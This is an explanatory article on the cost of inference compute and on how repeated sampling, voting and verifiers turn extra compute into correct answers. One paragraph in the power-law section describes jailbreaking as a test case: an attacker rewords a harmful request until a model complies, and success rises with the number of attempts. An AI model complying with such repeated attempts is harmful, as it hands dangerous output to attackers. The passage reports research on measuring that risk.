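# Inference compute as the price of capability gains made without training

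## What does it cost to run a model, and why can a gain look free?

Inference compute is the computation that a finished AI model uses each time it runs. Training compute is the computation that a developer uses beforehand to produce the model. A developer can improve performance by training a larger model on more text, or by using more computation on each question put to an existing model, for example by generating many answers and keeping the best one. Training is a large one-time expense, while extra inference adds a small expense to every question.

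The models discussed here are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. A language model handles text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. It predicts the next token by multiplying a numerical form of the text with its parameters, or weights, which are stored numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, software runs the model over trillions of tokens and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The weights then stay fixed. To answer a question, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

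### Counting the arithmetic

Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Two rules of thumb underlie most estimates, and both go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. For a model with N parameters and a training text of D tokens:

- running the model takes about 2N FLOP per token;
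- training it takes about 6ND FLOP in total.

The 2 in 2N counts the one multiplication and one addition that each weight performs for every token. Training needs the same forward pass, then a backward pass to work out how each weight should change. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open model for writing code, explains that the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because it computes gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs of each layer. Training therefore takes 2N + 4N = 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens. Many recent models use only part of their weights for any one token, and for these N means the active part. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters, of which only 32 billion are active.

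The 2N rule omits attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the tokens before it, which requires more arithmetic as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues' formula implies that, for a model of standard shape, attention adds a fraction of roughly n/(12d) to the 2N, where n is the number of tokens in the context and d is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token). For a model with 100 billion parameters and a width of 10,000, attention adds less than 1% at 1,000 tokens of context, but at 120,000 tokens it requires as much arithmetic as all the weights together.

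### From arithmetic to money

Whoever runs a model pays for chip time, which does not closely track FLOP. A chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory as well as do the arithmetic. These tasks overlap, so the slower one determines how long the work takes.

Whether arithmetic or memory traffic is the limit depends on what the model is doing. In prefill, the model reads the prompt. The chip can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel, so each weight it fetches is used for thousands of tokens, and arithmetic is the limit. In decoding, the model writes its answer. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch the weights again for every token, and memory traffic becomes the limit. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) measured the difference on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. With settings chosen for high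 volume, the chips reached 76% of their peak arithmetic speed in prefill and 33% in decoding. With settings chosen for quick replies, the figures were 43% and 14%.

Decoding for one user at a time would be far less efficient, leaving more than 99% of the arithmetic capacity of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, idle. In *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, Singh (2026) calculates from the chip's specifications that it can perform about 295 FLOP in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A weight stored in two bytes needs only two FLOP per token, or 1 FLOP per byte.

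Providers get around this by batching: they serve many users together, fetch each weight once, and apply it to the next token of every user's answer. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, puts the simplest case, one chip and short texts, into a formula. With b users in the batch, p bytes per weight, memory bandwidth W and arithmetic speed F, one decoding step takes

time per step = max( pN / W , 2Nb / F ).

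The left-hand term, the time to fetch the weights, does not change with b. While it is the larger term, doubling the number of users halves the cost per token. The saving stops when the terms are equal, at b = pF / 2W, or about 295 users on an H100 with two-byte weights. Beyond that point, a bigger batch makes users wait longer without lowering the cost per token.

This arrangement works less well for long texts. To avoid recomputing the whole text for every new token, the model stores intermediate results for each token so far in a key-value cache (KV cache), which the chip rereads at every step. Users can share the weights, but each needs a separate cache. For Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta whose weights fill 140 GB, Singh calculates that a single text of 128,000 tokens adds a cache of 42 GB. With four such users in one batch, the caches cause more memory traffic than the weights.

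*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, estimates how prompt length affects the supply of tokens. Epoch modelled Kimi K2.6 running on all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, and fitted its performance model to 111 real benchmark runs. With 1,000-token answers, the chips could write about 20 billion tokens a second if prompts were 8,000 tokens long, but only about 500 million, a fortieth as many, if prompts were 128,000 tokens long. The drop is partly because longer prompts take more work to read.

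Two ways of using the same number of FLOP can therefore cost quite different amounts. By the 2N rule, a hundred answers of 1,000 tokens take as many FLOP as one answer of 100,000 tokens. But the hundred short answers can run in parallel in one batch, while the long one has to be generated one token at a time, with a growing cache. Ignoring the prompt, the long answer requires about a hundred times as much cache reading in total.

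### Why the gain looks free

There are four main ways to use more compute at inference. Repeated sampling draws many independent answers to the same question, so that at least one is more likely to be correct. Reranking scores several candidate answers with a verifier (anything that can judge an answer, such as a test suite or a scoring model) and submits the one with the best score. Tree search builds solutions step by step, extending the promising ones and dropping the rest. In a long reasoning trace, the model works through the problem in writing before it gives an answer.

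All four techniques leave the model's weights unchanged, so no one's accounts show a new training run. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed such techniques and listed two costs for each: a one-time cost, as a share of the original training compute, and the multiple by which each use becomes more expensive.

| Technique | One-time cost | Cost of each use |
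|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (asking the model to reason step by step) | none | 10 times |
| Tree of thoughts (a form of tree search) | none | 100 times |
| Verifier that picks from 100 candidates | about 0.05% of training | 200 times |

If you look only at the middle column, the improvement seems to cost almost nothing. Davidson and colleagues point out that the inference cost is trivial when the aim is to demonstrate a capability once, but matters a great deal in large-scale deployment. A single run uses very little compute compared with training. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) gives the rule of thumb that one inference takes about the square root of the training compute, with a lot of variation. A 200-fold increase still leaves a single run small next to training, but the extra compute is multiplied by the number of users.

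Published results have often made the cost harder to see. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) re-ran three elaborate coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and compared them with some simple baselines. One baseline called GPT-4 again, up to five times and with increasing randomness, whenever its program failed the example tests. It did about as well as the best of the elaborate agents. One of those agents, LATS, cost over 50 times more than this baseline. None of the papers that introduced the agents gave running cost as a headline figure, so readers could not tell whether a gain came from better design or more spending.

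Some evidence suggests that the habit is widespread. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) checked eight well-known papers that introduced benchmarks for AI agents and found that none reported inference cost in tokens, money or time. This was a small pilot scored by one person, and one of the eight papers did give the number of model calls. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), by contrast, records cost beside accuracy for every run. Its results also suggest that spending more does not guarantee a good result, since the most expensive model run was among those with the best accuracy for their budget on only one of its nine benchmarks.

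Even a fully reported inference cost is easy to underrate because it recurs. Kapoor and colleagues separate fixed costs, which a developer pays once, from variable costs, which come with every run. In one experiment, they spent some compute up front on finding shorter prompts for a question-answering system. This cut the variable cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and by 41% with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy, and the savings covered the initial cost after 1,350 questions. Training is the extreme case of a fixed cost. A developer can justify an enormous training run because any number of copies can then use the result, which Epoch AI calls the "train-once-deploy-many" property. Extra inference has to be repeated for every user, and drawing a hundred samples takes as much computation for the ten-millionth user as for the first. Falling prices per token reduce this cost but do not stop it from recurring.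 A developer who expects heavy use therefore has a reason to train more and spend less on each answer.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has N = 10¹¹ parameters (100 billion) and was trained on D = 10¹³ tokens (10 trillion). Training took 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each token the model writes takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. That is one thirty-billionth of the training compute, so small that people leave it out when they count compute.

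If the model writes 100 answers to each question and only the best is kept, each question takes 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. After 300 million questions, inference has used as much compute as training.

A thousand tokens is a short answer for a current reasoning model. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports an average of 15,434 tokens per query for 20 such models on competition mathematics, nearly all of them output. The table shows how many questions a model must answer at each length before inference uses as much compute as training.

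| Answers per question | At 1,000 tokens each | At 15,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 billion | 2 billion |
| 100 | 300 million | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 3 million | 200,000 |

Dividing 6ND by 2N leaves 3D, so whatever the model's size, inference compute matches training compute once the model has processed three tokens for every token in its training text. In the example, that means 3 × 10¹³ tokens. According to Epoch AI, Google claims to serve 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, and at that rate 3 × 10¹³ tokens take about seven hours. Google spreads that load over models of various sizes, so this only indicates scale. Still, it fits with Erdil's statement that the industry's total inference cost has grown to rival, and sometimes exceed, the cost of training.

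The sum leaves out the prompt, and reading a token also takes about 2N FLOP. With a prompt of 8,000 tokens, a single 1,000-token answer takes nine times the compute given above. But when the model writes 100 answers to the same prompt, it can read the prompt once and reuse the cache, so the prompt adds only 8%. The sum also leaves out attention, which adds little compute for short texts but a lot for contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

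The last omission is hardware utilisation. Training processes many tokens in parallel, as prefill does, so it tends to do more useful arithmetic per chip-hour than decoding. If training ran at the 76% utilisation that Pope and colleagues measured for prefill, and decoding at the 33% they measured for it, training and decoding would have used equal chip-hours after about 130 million questions instead of 300 million. Training runs rarely reach 76%, so the real figure is probably between the two.

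## How does repeated sampling buy correct answers?

Repeated sampling works only because a model's answers to the same question differ. The software picks each token at random, following the probabilities the model predicts. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model gives practically the same answer every time, so extra samples add almost nothing.

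Coverage, also called pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A problem counts as solved even if 99 of its 100 answers are wrong, so coverage reflects real performance only where a reliable verifier, such as a proof checker or a good test suite, can recognise the correct answer. Elsewhere it is an upper limit, because an answer must still be chosen from the samples, and methods such as majority voting stop benefiting from extra samples much earlier than coverage does.

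### From one try to many

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a single sample succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 100 samples and 95% with 300. For small p, a 95% chance of success takes about 3/p samples, so a problem with a tenth of the success rate requires ten times as many. Each extra sample also adds less than the one before, because sample k + 1 helps only if the first k all failed. It therefore adds p(1 − p)^k to the chance of success.

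Real sets of problems mix easy and hard ones. Take a set with three equally common kinds of problem, which the model solves with probability 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 per try:

| Samples per problem | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 88% |

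Each tenfold increase in samples adds 20 to 35 percentage points to coverage because it solves a harder set of problems. Going from 1 to 10 samples mostly solves problems with p = 0.1, going from 10 to 100 mostly solves those with p = 0.01, and going from 100 to 1,000 mostly solves those with p = 0.001. Coverage rises in nearly a straight line when the number of samples is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

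Each additional solved problem takes many more samples than the last, even though that line looks like steady progress. In this example, solving one more problem takes about 42 extra samples when going from 1 to 10 samples per problem, 280 when going from 10 to 100, and 3,000 when going from 100 to 1,000.

Putting the average success rate into the formula greatly overstates coverage. The average p here is 3.7%, which would give 98% coverage at 100 samples, but the true figure is 58%. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that using the average always overstates coverage when problems differ in difficulty and the model gets more than one try.

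In practice nobody knows p, so researchers estimate pass@k from samples. Drawing exactly k answers per problem and checking whether any is correct gives a noisy result. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the usual remedy comes from the paper that introduced Codex, an early model for writing code. Draw n answers, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of k of them includes a correct one:

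estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 10 answers, one of them correct, pass@5 comes to 1 − 126/252 = 50%. Putting c/n = 0.1 into the simpler formula would give 41%, and on average that shortcut underestimates. The estimator assumes that the n answers are independent draws from the model, and it becomes unstable when n is not much larger than k.

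### Ten thousand tries per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem, or 250 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports and requests from GitHub. Each attempt on SWE-bench Lite is a long session in which the model searches and edits a code repository, and the solution has to pass the repository's own tests. The models are long out of date, but the results show how much sampling alone can add.

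| Problem set | Model | Coverage with fewer samples | Coverage with more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | Pythia-160M | 0.27% at 1 | 57% at 10,000 |
| MATH | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 82.9% at 100 | 98.4% at 10,000 |
| CodeContests (competitive programming) | Gemma-2B | 0.02% at 1 | 7.1% at 10,000 |
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% at 1 | 56% at 250 |

The best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite at the time, which combined GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43% of the problems. With enough samples, DeepSeek's weaker model solved more.

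Brown and colleagues also compared prices, giving all the models the same agent software:

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

Five cheap attempts solved more issues than one expensive attempt, for less than a third of the money. The headline result of 56% took 250 attempts at each of 300 issues. At the same $0.0072 per attempt, that cost $540, about ten times as much as Claude's single attempts. Going from 5 to 250 attempts multiplied the cost by 50 but did not quite double the number of issues solved.

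Whether a small model with many samples beats a large one with few depends on the task. With inference FLOP held equal, Llama-3-8B always reached higher coverage than Llama-3-70B on MATH, grade-school word problems and formal proofs, but the larger model nearly always did better on CodeContests. FLOP counts probably overstate the resources that repeated sampling needs, since many answers to one prompt can be generated in the same batch and the prompt processed only once.

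High coverage could come from lucky guesses, because a mathematics answer is often a small whole number that a model might hit by chance in 10,000 tries. To check this, Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers to the grade-school problems, and found the reasoning valid in over 90% of them. That is reassuring for these problems, but only 15 of the 105 came from problems that the model solved in fewer than one try in ten, and three of those 15 belonged to a problem with a wrong answer key. Lucky guesses are a greater concern in multiple-choice tests, because random guessing will eventually pick every option.

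The automatic tests had faults too. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues, the tests could pass a solution on one run and fail it on another, which gives a system with 250 attempts more chances to pass by luck. Results were similar without those issues. On CodeContests, 35 of 122 problems with known correct Python solutions had tests that rejected at least one of those solutions.

### Why the average follows a power law

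Brown and colleagues found that they could fit most of their coverage curves with the formula

log(coverage) ≈ a·k^b,

where a and b are negative numbers that depend on the model and the task. This is a power law: multiplying k by ten always shrinks the logarithm by the same factor. At high coverage, the logarithm (with its sign reversed) is nearly equal to the share of problems still unsolved, so that share also falls by a constant factor for every tenfold increase in samples.

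This is puzzling because the formula for a single problem implies much faster progress. The chance that a problem is still unsolved after k samples, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially, so each additional sample, rather than each tenfold increase, multiplies it by the same factor. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that individual problems behave this way and traced the power law to the mix of difficulties across problems.

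Suppose the per-sample success rates p in a set of problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that all k samples fail on a problem is (1 − p)^k, which averages exactly 1/(k + 1) across the set, so 10% of problems remain unsolved after 9 samples and 1% after 99. If every problem had p = 0.5, the same average success rate, only 0.2% would remain unsolved after 9 samples. The difference comes from the few problems with very low p, which make up nearly all of the unsolved ones.

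If p is the chance that one sample solves a problem, k samples solve most problems with p well above 1/k and few with p well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. If that share shrinks as a power of 1/k, coverage follows a power law with the same exponent. Schaeffer and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, both this and the converse, that a power law in coverage implies a power-law tail of very hard problems.

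One of their test cases, jailbreaking, shows what happens without such a tail. In jailbreaking, an attacker varies a harmful request until a model complies. For most models, the average success rate followed a power law in the number of attempts. Llama 3 8B complied with every request within the sampling budget, so there were no nearly impossible cases, and its success rate rose faster than any power law.

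The exponent determines how many more samples further progress takes. If the unsolved share falls as k^(−b), with b now positive, halving it takes 2^(1/b) times as many samples. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) estimated b at 0.34 for a small Llama model on HumanEval and at 0.12 for the SWE-bench Lite attempts that Brown and colleagues had published. At those values, halving the unsolved share takes about 8 times as many samples on HumanEval and about 320 times as many on SWE-bench Lite. The second figure fits Brown and colleagues' original result, in which 250 times as many attempts cut the unsolved share from 84% to 44%.

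### Problems that sampling does not reach

With unlimited samples, coverage approaches the share of problems for which p is above zero. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes problems where p is exactly zero from the much more common ones where p is tiny and the obstacle is the budget. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually solve every problem. But a problem with p = 0.000001 needs about three million samples for a 95% chance of success. At DeepSeek's price per attempt on SWE-bench Lite, that would cost about $22,000 for one issue.

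Repeated sampling makes more use of what a model can already do occasionally, so it helps little where training has left p, the chance that a single sample is correct, close to zero. All eight models in the Pythia family scored zero on CodeContests after 10,000 samples per problem, probably because their training text contained little code. For any one problem, 10,000 failures in a row show only that p is probably below 0.0003, which doesn't distinguish a problem the model can't solve from one it would solve with many more samples.

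### When samples fail together

The formula for pass@k also assumes that attempts at the same problem are independent. Suppose a system writes one plan and then makes ten attempts to carry it out. The plan is sound with probability 0.2, and each attempt at a sound plan succeeds half the time. Each attempt therefore has p = 0.1, and if the ten were independent, at least one would succeed 65% of the time. But if the plan is unsound, all ten fail, so coverage cannot exceed 20% however many attempts the system makes.

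Separate samples from an unchanged prompt do not have this problem. Bay and Yearick analysed five sessions in which a small Llama model answered each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. If something about a session had made its answers succeed or fail together, the success rate on a given problem would have varied between sessions more than chance would explain. It hardly did, and the estimated correlation was 0.0007.

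Across a benchmark, two tries at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together because some problems are easier than others. In the data from Brown and colleagues, this correlation was between 0.4 and 0.6. Bay and Yearick calculate that, for estimating a model's average accuracy on a benchmark, 10,000 answers to one problem are only about as informative as two independent answers, so an evaluator should add problems instead of samples.

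Coverage can keep rising after two samples. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* shows this with two hypothetical sets of problems, each with an average success rate of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.1. In the first set, success rates vary smoothly and none is zero, so coverage climbs towards 100%. In the second, 53% of problems have a success rate of 0.19 and the rest have a rate of zero, so coverage levels off at 53%. You can't tell from the correlation alone which set you have.

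Independent samples can still be repetitive. In the five-session data, the 256 answers to a typical problem had about as much variety as 13 equally common answers. When a model keeps making the same mistake, p is low and each new sample is likely to repeat it. Higher temperature, differently worded prompts or a mixture of models can make the answers more varied, but this improves coverage only if some of the new answers are correct.

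### Forecasting large budgets from small ones

A developer may want to know what 10,000 samples per problem would achieve before paying for them. The standard estimator works only for sample counts up to the number already drawn, so predicting the result from fewer samples requires extrapolation. This is difficult because a small sample often can't distinguish a hard problem from a much harder one. Ten samples will all fail 90% of the time on a problem with a 1% chance of success per sample, and 99% of the time on one with a 0.1% chance. With 1,000 samples, the model will almost certainly solve the first problem but has only a 63% chance of solving the second.

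*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) examines the common practice of fitting a straight line to the early part of the curve on logarithmic axes. The fitted points all come from the same samples, so they are not independent evidence, and some are much noisier than others. The early slope may also differ from the later one. Suppose the unsolved share after k samples is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. It falls from 100% at one sample to 17% at ten, and a straight line through those points predicts 0.5% at 1,000. The true value is ten times that, 5%, because the second term shrinks slowly and by then makes up nearly all of the total.

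In tests on programming, mathematics and jailbreaking data with 10,000 real samples per problem, straight-line forecasts often predicted success rates above 100%. An earlier method from Schaeffer and colleagues, which first estimates the distribution of problem difficulties, consistently predicted too little coverage at large k. Kazdan and colleagues got closer by fitting a flexible beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and failures, and by giving more of the samples to the problems with the fewest successes. Their forecasts still depend on the real difficulties roughly following that distribution, and with 10,000 samples per problem they could not check success rates below about 0.0001.

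Even within the range already sampled, a reliable accuracy curve takes far more answers than a rough one. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) studied the accuracy of the best-scored answer among k, for k from 1 to 64, on 100 questions. Drawing the curve took 6,400 answers. Guaranteeing with 95% confidence that every point was within about 3 percentage points of the true accuracy took 192,000 answers with a standard design and 79,133 with the paper's own, which also works for pass@k.

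### More solved problems from the same budget

So far every problem has received the same number of samples. When there are many problems and a limited budget, it is better to divide the samples unevenly. Meir and colleagues propose a method called Reset and Discard, which gives every problem one attempt, removes the ones the model solves, and repeats this with the rest until the budget runs out. The method needs a verifier to identify the solved problems.

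The next attempt is always best used on the problem with the fewest failures so far, because each failure makes it more likely that a problem is hard. In the example with three kinds of problem, an untried problem has a 3.7% chance of being solved on the first attempt. After 10 failures the chance of solving it on the next attempt is 2.0%, and after 100 it is 0.4%, because the problem is by then probably one of the harder kinds. Meir and colleagues prove that, for independent attempts at problems whose difficulty is unknown in advance, no other way of dividing the attempts solves more problems on average.

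Their comparison was with solving to completion, which means staying with each problem until the model solves it and only then moving on. Using the SWE-bench Lite attempts from Brown and colleagues, they simulated both methods on the 266 issues with consistent tests:

| Share of issues solved | Attempts, solving to completion | Attempts, Reset and Discard | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,340 | 95 | 35 times |
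| 15% | 9,576 | 293 | 33 times |
| 25% | 16,165 | 922 | 18 times |

A small Llama model with a budget of one attempt per problem solved 81% of the 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K with Reset and Discard, compared with 34% by solving to completion.

These savings are large partly because solving to completion can use up a limited budget on one nearly impossible problem. The advantage also shrinks as the budget grows. With three attempts per problem on GSM8K, the figures were 99.0% and 98.3%. Both methods need the same number of attempts on average to solve every problem in a set.

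For most users, it is fairer to compare Reset and Discard with giving every problem the same number of samples, as Brown and colleagues did. Reset and Discard then saves only the attempts that would have gone to problems already solved. In the three-kind example, it reaches 58% coverage with an average of 56 attempts per problem instead of 100. On SWE-bench Lite, 44% of issues were still unsolved after 250 attempts. Either method would have used all 250 attempts on those issues, so Reset and Discard must save less than 56% of the total attempts at that level of coverage.

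Verifier errors reduce the advantage further. Meir and colleagues simulated a checker for HumanEval that accepted 5% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of correct ones. With a budget of one attempt per problem, Reset and Discard correctly solved 61% of problems, while solving to completion correctly solved 22%. With five attempts per problem, both reached 84%, below the 88% that Reset and Discard achieved with a perfect checker, because neither method retries a problem after the checker accepts a wrong answer.

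## What does it take to pick out the right answer?

A system that samples a hundred answers usually has to submit just one. Its accuracy is therefore the product of two chances:

accuracy = coverage × chance of choosing a correct answer when there is one.

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) uses this identity to plan how a system should allocate its inference compute. Drawing more samples never lowers coverage, but it can lower the chance of choosing correctly. In Bay and Yearick's data on a small Llama model, at least one of 256 answers was correct for 88% of the 500 mathematics problems, but the most common answer was correct for only 45%. The system therefore chose correctly on about half of the problems for which it had a correct answer.

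The main selection rules differ in what they cost and in how they fail:

| Selection rule | Cost on top of the samples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote: submit the most common answer | almost none | the most common answer may be wrong |
| Tests: submit a program that passes | processor time, no model calls | tests miss some bugs |
| Trained scoring model: submit the answer with the highest score | training once, then one pass over each candidate | some wrong answers score highly |
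| Model as judge: ask a language model whether each answer is correct | about one generation per call | judges accept plausible wrong answers |
| Formal proof checker: submit a proof that passes | processor time, no model calls | few problems come in a formal language |

A scoring model uses less compute than a judge that reasons in writing, because it only has to read each candidate, not generate text. Iyengar counts a judge call as one generation and a test run as zero, so a budget of 100 generations allows 50 candidates with one judge call each, or 10 candidates with nine calls each.

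### Majority voting

Majority voting works only when answers are short enough to compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, with the rest scattered. As the number of samples grows, the wrong answer becomes almost certain to win the vote, so accuracy on this problem falls from 30% towards zero while coverage rises towards 100%. If the most common wrong answer came up only 20% of the time, the vote would settle on the correct answer, even though the model is wrong 70% of the time.

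With enough samples, voting accuracy across a benchmark levels off at the share of problems whose most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling. On the 500 mathematics problems, voting reached its 45% plateau by about 64 samples. The model answered only 20% of the problems correctly in more than half of its samples, so for over half of the problems voting got right, the correct answer won without a majority because the wrong answers were scattered. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 100% coverage with 10,000 samples, but voting levelled off at 87%.

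*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) gives an extreme example from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, generated 200 solutions to one problem. The wrong answer "1" appeared 124 times and the correct answer, 601, appeared only once, so a vote could not pick it out. But when the same model checked each solution 50 times, the correct one scored 98%, while the solutions ending in "1" scored 36%.

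### A verifier that accepts some wrong answers

Most verifiers make mistakes, and even a small error rate can matter a lot when correct answers are rare. Suppose a model is right 2% of the time, and a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. The system samples answers until the verifier accepts one, then submits it.

Out of 1,000 answers, 20 are correct and the verifier accepts them all. It also accepts 49 of the 980 wrong answers. That makes 69 acceptances, or one in every 14.5 tries. Only 20 of the 69 are correct, so the submitted answer is right 29% of the time.

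In general, let p be the chance that a sample is correct, t the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Each sample then has a chance s = tp + f(1 − p) of passing. Iyengar shows that, with N samples, the chance of submitting a correct answer is

accuracy = (tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The right-hand factor is the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The left-hand factor, the share of accepted answers that are correct, does not depend on N, so it sets a ceiling on accuracy. For the example:

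| Samples | Coverage | Chance of choosing correctly, given coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 81% | 15% |
| 100 | 87% | 33% | 29% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 29% | 29% |

With a small number of samples, the verifier seems nearly perfect because the system rarely draws a wrong answer that passes. Beyond 100 samples, coverage still rises but accuracy does not.

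The ceiling is much lower on harder problems. With the same verifier, it would be 83% for a model that is right 20% of the time, but only 4% for one that is right 0.2% of the time. False acceptances therefore do the most damage on the hard problems that need the most samples. If the verifier accepted 0.5% of wrong answers instead of 5%, the ceiling in the example would rise from 29% to 80%, though getting an answer accepted would take 40 tries on average.

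Rejecting correct answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer but rejects half of the correct ones, the system needs twice as many tries but still ends up with a correct answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) points out that formal proof checkers behave roughly like this. A checker may run out of time on a valid proof, but any proof it accepts is valid. This guarantee covers only the formal statement, which someone still has to translate correctly from the original question, and most fields have no such checker.

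### Trained scoring models

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues gave an early demonstration of learned verification in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced GSM8K. They briefly trained a GPT-3 model on the dataset's 7,500 training problems and sampled 100 solutions to each. They labelled every solution by whether its final answer was correct, then trained a second model to predict that label. To answer a new problem, the system generated 100 solutions and submitted the one the second model scored highest.

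With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model also trained on GSM8K problems, which gave only one answer and had no verifier. The gain was about as large as that from making the model 30 times bigger. But the small model had to write 100 solutions, and a verifier of the same size had to read them. By the 2N rule, that takes about seven times as many FLOP per question as one answer from the large model, if the solutions are equally long.

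Accuracy rose up to 400 samples per problem, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search is more likely to find wrong solutions that happen to score very highly. Iyengar's analysis of top-score selection explains how this can happen. As the number of samples grows, the winning score moves closer to the top of the verifier's range. Eventually, accuracy depends on how often the verifier is right about those top-scoring answers, however well it separates good from bad answers elsewhere. Cobbe and colleagues got better results by taking a vote among several of the top-scoring solutions.

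### Tests that miss bugs

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling for programming, where tests are the usual verifier. They used HumanEval and MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks, because both have an original test suite and a much larger extended one. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to determine whether a program was correct. For each model, they sampled at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, then counted how many that passed the original tests failed the extended ones.

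Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests despite being wrong. For many of these models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single try, so no amount of resampling would let them match it. The gap came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks analyzed, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong.

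Iyengar reports a seemingly opposite trend in the same data. The original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The two results are compatible because they use different denominators. A strong model's mistakes are subtle, so a larger share of them pass, but it makes so few that most of its accepted programs are still correct.

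Wrong programs that pass can also do harm, for example by putting a hidden bug into a product. Stroebl and colleagues therefore assigned a value of 1 to each correct submission, a negative value to each wrong one, and 0 to submitting nothing. They treated computation as free and asked how many attempts gave the best result.

Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval shows why the best number is small. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of success per try, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. Each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, and on hard tasks most accepted programs are wrong. These figures give the following chances for each attempt, if the tests have rejected all the earlier ones:

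| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Attempt pays if an error costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% | 5.1 times the benefit |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% | 0.7 times |

If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a correct answer does good, the system should make one attempt and give up if that attempt fails the tests. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm, the system should not try at all.

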